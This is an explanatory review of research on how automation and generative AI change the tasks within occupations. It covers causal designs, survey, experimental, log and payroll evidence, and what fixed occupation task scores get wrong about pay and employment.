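6. Does a second source with different weaknesses agree? Freeman and colleagues and the later results from Cavounidis and colleagues both rely on O\*NET, so an error in its ratings could affect both. Agreement between O\*NET and newspaper ads is stronger evidence.

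## Testing whether automation caused the change

Even if a change in an occupation's tasks passes every check for measurement error, automation may not have caused it. If bank tellers spend more of the week checking customers' identities than they did ten years ago, the cause may be machines that took over the cash work or a new law against money laundering. New management, trade and a better-educated workforce can also change tasks, and a decomposition can't separate these causes.

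Workers whose jobs are already changing tend to adopt new tools sooner, so comparing users of a tool with non-users can't show by itself whether the tool caused the change. For example, a bank teller retraining as a financial adviser has more reason to try a chatbot than one who counts notes all day. A survey would then find that chatbot users' tasks had changed more, even if the chatbot had no effect. The same objection applies to Spitz-Oener's results for computers.

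To estimate a causal effect, researchers need to know how the same jobs would have changed without the technology. They can't observe that, so they look for a comparison group that lacked the technology for reasons unrelated to the group's tasks, such as firms that bought their machines a few years later or workers who lost a lottery for software licenses.

### Exposure, adoption and effect

An exposure score rates what a technology could do in a job. Adoption is whether anyone in that job uses it, and the effect is how its use changes the work. If a law firm forbids chatbots, its lawyers have high exposure and no adoption. If another firm's lawyers use one every day to polish the letters they have always written, adoption is high but their tasks may hardly change.

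Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, measured adoption directly with a representative survey of American workers. In 80% of occupations, and for 40% of job tasks, at least one in five workers used generative AI, but in most of these cases fewer than half did. Exposure measures explained only about half of the variation in adoption across workers, partly because some people used AI for many more tasks than others who did similar work. An occupation's exposure score is therefore only a rough measure of whether its workers use AI, and it is even less reliable as a measure of whether their tasks have changed.

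### Danish firms that bought machines

Company accounts record when a firm bought machinery, so researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory. Hellsten, Pulito and Schroeder (2026), in *Automation and the Changing Composition of Skill Demand*, searched the accounts of Danish firms from 2008 to 2021 for sudden large investments. They counted a year as an automation event if the firm's spending on machinery was its highest in any year, more than four times its average, and more than €15,000. About 31% of the firms had such an event. On average, these firms' stock of machinery roughly doubled from three years before the event to three years after. Import records suggest that most of the new equipment was machinery that can run on its own, such as industrial robots and numerically controlled lathes.

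In these data, firms that automated had higher revenues and fewer employees than firms that never did, so Hellsten and colleagues compared each automating firm only with firms that automated later. This method is called staggered difference-in-differences. In an invented example, firm A automates in 2012 and firm B in 2016. Between 2011 and 2014, the share of soft skills rises from 40% to 52% in A's job ads and from 41% to 45% in B's. B's 4-point rise is the estimate of what would have happened at A without the machines, so the estimated effect is 12 − 4, or 8 percentage points. From 2016, B has machines too and drops out of the comparison.

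The outcome measure uses 58,728 job ads that automating firms placed on a large Danish job site. Software picked out the requirements in each ad and sorted them into soft skills (such as social skills and management), complex hard skills usually learned in higher education (such as engineering), and simpler hard skills (such as administrative support). The measure therefore captures tasks only indirectly, through the skills firms ask for. If a firm starts asking for more social skills in its managers, those managers probably do more coordinating, but the ads don't record that directly.

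Automation raised the share of soft skills in ads for managers and professionals by about 8 percentage points. That share was 43% in the year before automation. The increase also appeared within single occupations, including chief executives, so it did not come only from firms switching to different kinds of manager. For production workers, the estimated effects on all three kinds of skill were close to zero. For administrative and service workers, the estimates were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

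But production work may have changed in ways that job ads didn't show. Production workers took about five more publicly funded retraining courses per 100 workers after automation, most commonly in transport, construction, metalwork and welding. The records don't show whether the employer or the worker chose the course, so this is only suggestive evidence that the work changed. Total employment at automating firms fell by about 8%, mainly because they hired fewer people.

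Hellsten and colleagues also decomposed the change in skill demand between the three years before automation and the three years after it. They report in their abstract that changes within occupations made up 14–39% of the total change.

| Within-occupation part of all movement | Soft skills | Complex hard skills | Simpler hard skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and professionals | 20% | 14% | 34% |
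| Administrative and service workers | 31% | 34% | 39% |
| Production workers | 27% | 29% | 35% |

These percentages are descriptive and don't measure how much within-occupation change automation caused. The decomposition includes only automating firms and has no comparison group, so it also includes the effects of everything else that changed in those years. For production workers, the within-occupation part is around 30% even though the causal estimates are close to zero. Like Wang and colleagues' percentages, these percentages also ignore the signs of the parts, so they are not comparable with ordinary within shares.

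The 8-point effect is fairly convincing but not conclusive. Firms that automated early and those that automated late showed no significant difference in trend beforehand, and the effect remained when Hellsten and colleagues changed the definition of a large investment. The effect is significant at the 1% level, but it is one of nine main estimates (three kinds of skill in three groups of workers). If automation had no effect and the nine estimates were independent, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one would be significant at that level. The effect also disappeared when Hellsten and colleagues identified automation from firms' direct imports of machinery instead of from the firms' accounts.

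A more basic difficulty is that firms choose when to automate. A company that launches a new product may buy machines and look for managers who can coordinate the launch in the same year. Its skill requirements would not have differed from other firms' beforehand, so a check of earlier trends would not reveal the problem, even though the launch, rather than the machines, caused the change. The study also covers factory and warehouse equipment up to 2021, so it is evidence that automation can change the content of managers' jobs, but not that generative AI has done so.

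### Generative AI in 35 European countries

The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey asked about both AI and changes in tasks. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses answers from about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. About 12% said they used AI at work, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. The question asked about AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations" and gave ChatGPT and similar products as examples, so a few people may have had other software in mind. Use rose with occupations' exposure to AI, from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth to nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth.

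Among computer users with similar jobs and personal characteristics, AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than others to say that technology had removed some of their tasks and 10 points more likely to say that it had created new ones. AI could have caused these gaps, or they could arise because people whose jobs are changing adopt AI sooner.

Henseke used a shift-share instrument to separate the two explanations. This design estimates causal effects, unlike a shift-share decomposition. An instrument is a variable that affects how many people use a technology but has no other connection with the outcome. The method has four steps.

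1. Sort workers who use computers into cells, each containing one broad occupational group in one country, such as professionals in Norway. For each of the 344 cells, calculate the share of workers who use AI and the shares who say that technology removed or created tasks.
2. Adjust for the average level of task change in each occupational group and each country. Professionals may report more change than machine operators everywhere, and Norwegians more than Romanians in every occupation, without AI having anything to do with it.
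3. Predict each cell's use of AI by multiplying the occupation's exposure (the "share") by the rate of AI use in the rest of the country's workforce (the "shift"). The prediction is highest for exposed occupations in countries where AI is popular.
4. Test whether workers report more task change where predicted use is higher. This ignores differences in actual use that the prediction doesn't explain, including those that arise because people in changing jobs sought out AI.

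An invented example with two countries and two occupations shows the arithmetic.

| | Professionals | Machine operators | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI, high-adoption country | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Use AI, low-adoption country | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Report new tasks, high-adoption country | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
| Report new tasks, low-adoption country | 40% | 25% | 15 points |

The gap in AI use is 25 percentage points wider in the high-adoption country, and the gap in new tasks is 5 points wider. Dividing 5 by 25 gives an effect of 0.20, which means that moving everyone in a cell from not using AI to using it would raise the share who report new tasks by 20 percentage points.

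Henseke's estimates are below in the same units. The 95% ranges, calculated here from the published standard errors, show which effects are compatible with the data.

| Method | Technology removed tasks | Technology created tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison of cells | +19 (5 to 32) | +65 (54 to 76) |
| Adjusted for occupation and country | +3 (−14 to 21) | +21 (2 to 39) |
| Instrument | −25 (−51 to 1) | +10 (−22 to 42) |
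| Instrument, also adjusted for working from home | −48 (−102 to 6) | −1 (−56 to 55) |
| Instrument using firms' reports of AI use | −24 (−49 to 1) | +7 (−37 to 51) |

Most of the association in the simple comparison disappears after adjustment, so it mainly reflected differences between occupations and between countries. None of the instrumental-variable estimates differs significantly from zero, and Henseke concludes that early adoption had no detectable effect on the tasks workers reported.

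The ranges are too wide to show that the effect is small, at least for new tasks. The instrument's estimate of +10 points is the same as the gap between individual users and non-users, but it is not statistically significant because the method is much less precise. The data are compatible with AI creating new tasks for four in ten of its users, and also with a sizable effect in the opposite direction.

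The result for removed tasks is more informative. The upper end of the range is about 1 point, so if the method's assumptions hold, AI did not cause the 13-point gap between users and non-users. But the estimate is −25 points, which would mean AI makes workers much less likely to say technology has removed tasks. That is hard to believe, and could be due to chance or a failure of the assumptions.

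The main assumption is that nothing except AI changed exposed occupations more in countries with high AI adoption, but other digital technology might have. Henseke argues that this would push the estimates up and make the absence of an effect more convincing. It could also push them down if countries that are quick to adopt AI computerized their offices earlier, because their professionals may then have had fewer changes left to report in 2024. When Henseke adjusted for working from home, which is related to digital change, the instrument predicted AI use less well, so it had probably been capturing some of that change.

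The European result is also limited because it describes early use of generative AI tools much weaker than today's. Most interviews took place in the first half of 2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Henseke cites American surveys in which the share of workers using generative AI on the job rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026.

### New tasks in exposed Danish occupations

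Another approach is to ask workers what AI has changed. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations with high exposure to chatbots, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers. About 8% of users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots said that chatbots had given them entirely new tasks, compared with about 17% of users whose employers encouraged chatbot use, provided a company chatbot or offered training.

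These percentages cover only people who have used a chatbot, and more people had used one where employers encouraged it (76%) than where employers did nothing (41%). Among all workers, roughly 3% had new tasks in workplaces with no initiative (0.41 × 8%) and roughly 13% in workplaces that encouraged use (0.76 × 17%). The difference between workplaces is therefore larger among all workers than among chatbot users.

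Respondents described their new tasks in their own words. About 42% of the AI-related tasks involved producing content, such as prompting a chatbot for marketing copy and revising it. Another 35% involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace, such as writing rules for its use. The published figures add up to slightly more than 100%. A survey that reused its pre-2022 questions would miss most of these tasks.

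About 4% of people who didn't use chatbots reported additional work because of AI. Among teachers who had never used one, the figure was 10%, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to students' use of AI. Any study that compares users with non-users will miss this effect, because AI changes non-users' work too.

The survey is good evidence that chatbots created some new tasks by late 2024. A teacher who now has to spot AI-written homework is unlikely to be mistaken about the cause. The survey is much weaker evidence about how far jobs changed overall, because it counts a worker who writes one prompt a week the same as one whose whole job is different. It also has little information on tasks that workers stopped doing. About 85% of users said they used the time they saved to do other tasks, but they did not say how much time that was.

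It is less certain whether employers' initiatives caused the additional tasks. Firms' age, size, productivity and other observable traits explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement to use chatbots within occupations, so similar firms often made different choices. Comparing workplaces is therefore more credible than comparing users with non-users. But a firm already reorganizing its work may promote chatbots as part of the same plan.

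Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether chatbots caused changes in pay and hours, but not in tasks. They linked the survey to official records and compared chatbot users with non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%, even though some users had new tasks. They could not use the same method for tasks because Danish official records track workers' pay and hours every month but not what they do. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, emphasized the lack of economic impact, while the 2026 version gives more weight to the reorganization of work.

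### Giving some workers Copilot and others not

Random assignment removes the bias that arises when people whose jobs are already changing seek out new tools. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. The software recorded how much time people spent in each program, so the results don't depend on their memory.

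Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. Many workers seldom used it, so Dillon and colleagues also estimated the effect on regular users, those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. These users saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. To get this figure, the researchers essentially divided the 1.3 hours by the difference in the share of regular users between workers with and without access, which must have been about 36 percentage points. This method attributes the whole effect to regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved time. In a revised version from November 2025, the estimated saving is two hours a week among users.

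Dillon and colleagues found no significant change in the time workers spent in meetings or writing in Word, or in the number of documents they completed as the main editor. They concluded that workers had not changed the nature of their work or taken on new responsibilities. The estimate for meetings is precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about 25 minutes a week among regular users, who had spent about five hours a week in meetings. For Word, an increase of up to about 40 minutes is possible, which is large compared with the average of 1.6 hours.

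Whether this counts as a change in task content depends on whether one measures frequency or time. Copilot users answered about as many email conversations as before, but the time they spent on email fell substantially, from more than a quarter of a typical working week to about a fifth. Frequency questions like those in O\*NET and PIAAC would probably have missed this change.

The software also recorded nothing about the content of anyone's work. An analyst who switched from drafting reports to correcting Copilot's drafts could have spent the same number of hours in Word.

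The experiment measured the effects of giving a new tool to a few people, which may differ from the effects of a whole firm adopting it. The median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot. Workers can change how they deal with their own email, but they need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting or hand over responsibility for a report. Dillon and colleagues looked for larger effects in teams where more people had access and found no significant difference, but even in those teams only 37% of colleagues had access on average. The lack of change in responsibilities is therefore weak evidence about firms that reorganize around AI.

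### Freelance projects

Freelance marketplaces may show changes in how tasks are combined sooner than employment does, because a client can put together a new project in minutes. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compared about 36,000 ChatGPT conversations with projects clients posted on Upwork.

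For each of 63 categories of work, one test divides the category's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork postings in early 2023. A high ratio means that people often use ChatGPT for the work but seldom hired freelancers for it. If people were replacing freelancers with ChatGPT, the share of Upwork postings should have fallen by late 2025 for categories with a high ratio and risen for those with a low one. This happened in 43 of the 63 categories. For example, the share fell for content writing and rose for video production. Coin tosses would produce 43 or more matches less than 1% of the time, so the pattern is probably real. But it does not establish the cause, since demand for online video could have grown for other reasons.

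Chin and colleagues also used software to break postings down into tasks from a standard list of more than 400. They classed a posting as AI-related if it asked for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving AI output. These postings contained slightly more tasks than others, and a higher proportion of their task pairs were ones that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI. The difference in task pairs remained when they compared postings with similar numbers of tasks in the same line of work and month. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings.

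Part of the result on unusual pairs may follow from how "unusual" is defined. If a shop owner hires a freelancer to connect an AI model to the shop's website, the project combines a task that hardly existed before 2022 with an old one. That pair is bound to be historically rare, even if the rest of the freelancer's work hasn't changed. A stricter test would leave out the AI tasks and check whether the remaining tasks also appear in new combinations.

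The comparison of budgets has a similar weakness, because clients with bigger and more ambitious projects may be more likely to mention AI. Chin and colleagues say their evidence is descriptive and can show only a limited amount about whether AI use replaces paid freelance work. They also study projects rather than jobs. A freelancer may take on five small projects in a week or spend three months on one, so a change in how clients combine tasks need not change how freelancers divide their time.

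### What AI usage logs record

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET's occupations and task statements. For each task with enough data, it estimates the shares of use that are "automation", where the user largely hands the task over, and "augmentation", where the user and Claude work on it together. In the May 2026 data, identifying and classifying documents was 90% automation, while evaluating and editing manuscripts was 90% augmentation.

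Logs like these are the most direct evidence of which tasks people use AI for, and companies can update them far more often than a survey. They don't depend on memory, and they can pick up uses that nobody thought to ask about. But they describe conversations rather than workers. Counter and rental clerks ranked third among all occupations in the May 2026 data, with 2.7% of use. This is probably because many people ask for advice about products and the closest task statement belongs to rental clerks, not because the clerks themselves use Claude heavily. Bick and colleagues found more generally that measures based on chat logs assign too many conversations to generic activities that many occupations share.

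Even a correct match between a conversation and a task doesn't show who did the work before. The OpenAI research that Chin and colleagues cite found that 43.5% of work-related ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific activities were about tasks that traditionally belong to an occupation other than the user's. When requests for legal drafting increase, lawyers may be handing over their drafting, or shopkeepers may be writing contracts they would once have paid a lawyer to write. Either could change the tasks in lawyers' jobs, but in different ways.

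Logs also lack a denominator because they leave out people who don't use the product, tasks that users do without it, and the use of competing products. In the Anthropic data, only 10 of the 21 tasks listed for editors have figures. The other 11 appear as zeros because there was too little data to report, so the zeros don't show that editors never use AI for those tasks.

Above all, a log doesn't record how people spend the rest of the day. Suppose two editors each ask Claude to correct 50 manuscripts a month. One used to spend 20 hours a week on corrections, but now spends five and uses the other 15 to find new authors. The other still spends 20 hours on corrections, because the publisher now sends four times as many manuscripts. Their logs could be identical, although only the first editor's mix of tasks has changed.

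## What fixed occupation scores get wrong about pay and employment

Economists also use occupational task scores to explain changes in pay and employment. Typically, a researcher scores each occupation once, for routine work or exposure to AI, and checks whether pay or employment then grew more slowly in occupations with high scores. If tasks changed after the scoring, the researcher may explain clerks' pay in 2005 by work that most of them stopped doing in the 1990s.

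### Earnings inequality

In 1960, an American worker at the 90th percentile of earnings (earning more than 90% of workers) earned about 5.0 times as much as one at the 10th. By 2000 the ratio was about 6.5, a rise of 27 log points. In a 2017 working paper, Atalay and colleagues estimated how much occupational tasks contributed to the rise among men. With each occupation's tasks held fixed, tasks contributed about 3 log points. When they let the tasks change as newspaper job ads changed, the changing mix of tasks accounted for about 32 log points.

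Researchers used recentered influence function (RIF) regression to estimate how pay at one point of the distribution, such as the 10th percentile, would change if the workforce had slightly more of some characteristic. They then split the change in inequality into a composition effect, which comes from changes in the characteristics, and a wage structure effect, which comes from changes in the pay that goes with them.

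For tasks, the composition effect is the estimated response multiplied by the change in the workforce's average task content. Suppose each one-point fall in the average score for manual tasks widens the earnings gap by 2 log points. Employment shifts between occupations lower the average by 1 point, and changes within occupations lower it by another 9. Fixed scores capture only the first change and give an effect of 2 log points, while updated scores capture both and give 20.

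The wage structure effect can add to or offset the 32 log points, so they are not the net effect of tasks on inequality. RIF regression also doesn't model how workers change occupation when tasks change. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019), in *The Inequality Implications of Occupational Evolution*, therefore built a model in which workers choose the occupation that suits them best. They divided workers into 40 groups by sex, education and experience, and inferred each group's skill at five kinds of task from its earnings and occupations in 1960. They then changed only the tasks, to match the job ads of 2000. Inequality in the model rose by 16 log points among men, and by 23 among men and women together. Low-paid workers' earnings fell relative to those of other workers because they were relatively good at manual tasks, which employers wanted less.

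The later estimate for men is half the earlier composition effect but still much larger than 3. Its main weakness is the model's assumption that every change in the ads reflects a change in what employers demanded. If employers listed more analytical tasks because more graduates were applying, the estimate would count an effect of education as an effect of task change.

*Occupational Tasks and Wage Inequality in Germany* (Koomen and Backes-Gellner, 2022) applied RIF regressions to the pay of West German men from 1978 to 2006, with task scores updated from repeated worker surveys. Composition effects mattered little, so the large American composition effect is not a general rule. Changes in the pay for each kind of task explained up to half of the rise in inequality since the 1990s. During the 1990s, abstract tasks widened the pay gap at the top and routine tasks widened it at the bottom,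 where routine work was most common.

### Occupations that moved away from routine work

A fixed score puts every occupation that was once routine into one group, including those that later changed. Consoli and colleagues used their linked DOT and O\*NET series to separate the occupations that changed from those that did not. Among American occupations that were initially equally routine, employment and wages grew faster between 1980 and 2010 in those where routine work declined most. They conclude that moving toward other tasks allowed workers to avoid the decline in jobs and pay.

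Bachmann, Demir and colleagues (2022) followed individual workers in *The Role of Within-Occupation Task Changes in Wage Development*. They combined social security records of West German men in full-time jobs from 1985 to 2010 with four waves of the German task survey. Among 53 occupational groups, they defined the routine ones as those with the highest share of routine activities in 1985. These groups covered about a third of workers. They then split the routine groups into three by how much the share of non-routine cognitive activities, such as planning and negotiating, had grown by 2006.

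The estimates of pay growth come from comparing each man's pay with his own pay in the same occupation in other years, so that permanent differences between workers, such as ability, aren't mistaken for changes in what the occupation pays. Men in routine occupations that took on more cognitive work had pay growth similar to that of workers whose jobs had been mainly cognitive from the start, while men in occupations that stayed routine fell well behind.

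Ignoring the change in tasks would understate pay growth by up to 16 percentage points in the occupations that changed, and overstate it by up to 10.9 points in those that didn't. These errors partly cancel when researchers average across all routine occupations. This may be why earlier studies found that routine work carried a growing pay penalty in the United States but none in Germany.

Neither study proves that adapting to new tasks protects workers. If demand for mortgages rises, for example, banks might hire more tellers, pay them better and train them to advise borrowers. The occupation would become less routine as its pay and employment grew, but the demand for mortgages would have caused all three changes. In the American data, some of the measured shift away from routine work could also be a result of employment growth rather than its cause, because Consoli and colleagues count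 new job titles as part of an occupation's task change, and growing occupations probably acquire more new titles.

Bachmann and colleagues found that neither changes in the mix of workers nor differences between generations explained their result. But their method compares a man's pay only with his pay at other times in the same occupation. If a clerk can't do the new tasks and takes a worse job elsewhere, the method doesn't count his pay cut against the occupation he left. They also found that workers received more training in the occupations that changed. Training may have protected their pay, or employers may have trained people where they already expected business to grow.

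### Why the same change helps one worker and hurts another

Even an up-to-date occupational score gives only an average. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, built a model of how automation affects the pay of different workers in one occupation. It works as follows:

1. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, each with a weight equal to its share of working time.
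2. Workers have a separate skill at each task and must do the whole bundle, including the tasks they are bad at.
3. A worker's pay, in logarithms, is an amount common to the occupation plus the weighted average of his or her skills, plus a random element.
4. When a machine takes over a task, its weight falls to zero. The other weights rise in proportion until they add up to 1 again.
5. Workers compare what they could now earn in every occupation and decide whether to move.

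If a is the weight of the automated task before automation, a worker who stays has a change in log pay of

change in the common amount + a × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

where the average uses the occupation's weights. The common amount covers the effects that are the same for everyone in the occupation, such as the machine's productivity and the loss of work to it.

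Take two invented office workers, Anna and Ben, who have the same occupation code.

| Task | Weight before | Weight after | Anna's skill | Ben's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing records | 0.40 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Serving customers | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Coordinating work | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Before automation, Anna's weighted skill is 0.52 and Ben's is 0.50, so their pay is almost the same. Afterward, Anna's is 0.20 and Ben's is 0.70. If the common amount stays the same, Anna's pay falls by 27% (0.32 in logarithms) and Ben's rises by 22% (0.20). Their skills haven't changed, but automation has removed the task Anna was best at and given Ben more time for the tasks he was best at. In a model with fixed task weights, only the common amount could change, so their pay would rise or fall by the same percentage.

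To apply the model, Freund and Mann had to estimate skills that nobody had measured. They grouped almost 19,000 O\*NET task statements into 38 kinds of task and had a language model estimate how workers in each of 93 occupational groups divide their time among them. They then inferred skills from the jobs and pay of 6,033 Americans surveyed between 1979 and 2018. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their pay as an engineer is evidence of their coding skill, and their pay as an economist then helps to separate their writing skill from their coding skill. The occupations that people avoid are also evidence of their skills, since a good coder would be less likely to turn down a coding job.

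The 2025 version projects what would happen if machines fully took over processing and analyzing records, the kind of task most exposed to language models. Average pay rises in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks, but the people who worked in them beforehand lose on average. The averages rise largely because different people do the jobs. Workers who specialized in records leave for lower pay, and people who are good with customers but poor at record-keeping move in. A researcher who compared only average pay before and after automation would conclude that it had helped financial clerks.

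The newer version, which Freund and Mann (2026) presented in June, also lets the price of each occupation's output adjust. Machines take over part of every task, in proportion to its exposure, instead of eliminating one task. Moderate exposure now raises pay on average and high exposure lowers it, with wide differences within occupations. The extra pay for social skills rises, while the extra pay for analytical skills falls. Low earners gain somewhat more than high earners, but only when the model lets task weights change. The average effects are small at every level of pay, between about −1% and +3%.

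The two versions differ on who loses. In the first, the typical loser leaves an exposed occupation, while those who stay tend to gain. In the second, the largest gains and losses both occur among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. The losers stay because automation also lowers what they could earn in the jobs they would most naturally move to.

These are projections, not measurements of what AI has done to pay. The main evidence for them is that the model reproduces some earlier changes, including the rise in pay for social skills, but it fits other facts poorly. In the 2025 version, 18% of workers stay in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63% in the data, so the model probably overstates the gains from changing occupation. Freund and Mann report that differences within occupations make up 71.5% of the variation in pay in the data but 18.6% in the model,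 and call this a good match. They probably swapped the model's within-occupation and between-occupation shares, because the random element of pay alone would put more than a third of the variation within occupations.

The model also leaves out new tasks and assumes that skills never change. When Claude began writing code, Anthropic's engineers spent more time on the rest of their old job, but they also took on more checking. The exposure ratings date from 2023, and current language models can do much more. The direction of the average effect is therefore uncertain. It is safer to conclude that workers with the same exposure can fare very differently, because this requires only that people in an occupation have different strengths and that the mix of tasks changes.

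Average pay can stay nearly the same even when many workers' pay changes. A Danish study of chatbots, for example, ruled out average effects on earnings above 2%, but if half of chatbot users had gained 10% and the other half had lost 10%, the average effect would be zero.

### Removing easy tasks and removing hard ones

Automation can also change how many people are able to do a job. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare crossing guards with air traffic controllers, who both prevent collisions. Median annual pay in the United States is $36,370 for crossing guards and $137,380 for air traffic controllers. Both services are valuable, but far fewer people can direct aircraft. Expertise, in this sense, is scarce knowledge or ability that is needed for a valuable goal.

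If software takes over the easier part of an occupation, such as copying figures into a ledger, the work that remains requires more expertise on average. Fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. If software takes over the harder part, more people can do what remains. Satellite navigation, for example, lets people drive a taxi without memorizing a city's streets. Employment can then rise while pay falls.

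According to the summary of *Expertise* by MIT's center on the future of work, Autor and Thompson found in four decades of American data that automation raised pay and reduced employment in occupations where it removed inexpert tasks, and did the opposite where it removed expert ones. This may explain why routine occupations often lost workers while the pay of those who remained rose. A fixed exposure score can't distinguish the two cases. If AI could do half the tasks in each of two occupations, both get the same score, even if those are the inexpert tasks in one and the expert tasks in the other.

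The results partly conflict with those of Consoli and colleagues, who found that pay and employment both grew faster in occupations that shed routine work. Part of the difference may be that routine tasks are not always easy. Bookkeeping, for example, follows rules but requires training. The routine index can also fall because an occupation has gained analytical work, which may increase employment.

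Autor and Thompson also differ from Freund and Mann about who can replace whom. Their model ranks workers by expertise, so that an expert can do a less expert person's job but not the reverse. Freund and Mann don't rank workers this way, and Anna and Ben are each better than the other at some task. Autor and Thompson's approach seems better suited to occupations with a clear barrier to entry, like air traffic control, and Freund and Mann's to office jobs that combine many ordinary tasks.

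### Young workers in payroll records

Task surveys also miss some changes in employment, because they cover only people who have jobs. If a firm stops hiring graduates, the graduates it would have hired never receive the survey. Payroll records can show the missing hires, even if they list only each worker's occupation code and age.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. They gave each occupation an AI exposure score and tracked employment by age. After ChatGPT's release, employment fell among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, but not among older workers or in less exposed occupations. The total effect on employment was small. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), the pattern remained when they allowed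 for interest rates and remote work and when they left out technology firms.

The lab now updates the figures every month, using data on 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations (Fortune, 2026). In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the gap for young people in highly exposed occupations had grown to 19%, a change that no survey in this field could have detected so quickly. They found no large-scale loss of jobs.

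Payroll records can correct a mistaken reading of a task survey. Suppose a software company employs ten junior engineers who spend 80% of their time writing code and ten senior ones who spend 40%, for an average of 60%. The company stops replacing juniors who leave, until only four remain. The survey average falls to 51%, which looks like a sizable task change within the occupation, although nobody's job has changed. Payroll headcounts by age show that the average fell because the company has fewer juniors.

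Fixing the score beforehand is an advantage in this kind of comparison because it keeps the groups the same throughout. If researchers updated exposure as jobs changed, an occupation where AI had already taken over the exposed tasks might move into the less exposed group, and the comparison would then mix the cause with its effects.

Researchers still dispute whether AI caused the gap. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that had similar findings. It also cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that exposure was associated with higher employment across sectors in data through 2024. Tucker found that firms in exposed industries hired fewer young people right after ChatGPT appeared, though some of these trends may have begun earlier. Payroll records also don't show the mechanism. AI may be doing the simpler tasks that firms once gave to beginners, which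 would fit Autor and Thompson's account of rising expertise. To check that, researchers would need to know which tasks the remaining workers do and whether their pay has risen.

### Which questions occupation data can answer

Whether fixed task scores are good enough depends on the question.

| Question | Are occupation data with fixed task scores enough? |
|---|---|
| Is employment falling in exposed occupations, and at what ages? | Yes, if the scores predate the change |
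| Why did pay inequality rise over several decades? | No, the scores have to be updated for each period |
| Did workers in routine occupations fall behind? | No, this requires updated scores and the pay of the same people over time |
| Will automation raise or lower pay in an occupation? | No, it depends on which tasks automation removes and how much expertise they need |
| Who within an occupation will gain or lose? | No, this requires data on individual workers' tasks and skills |

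Updating the scores fixes some of these problems. Bachmann and colleagues gave everyone in an occupational group the same task scores but changed the scores over time, and that alone distinguished the routine occupations whose pay kept up from those whose pay fell behind. However, updated averages would still have given Anna and Ben the same scores.

The errors of up to 16 percentage points in the German data built up over 25 years. A fixed score would normally cause much smaller errors over two or three years, but generative AI may make scores go out of date faster. Anthropic's staff reported that the share of their work in which they used Claude had doubled in a year, so a 2024 score for software engineers may already be badly out of date.
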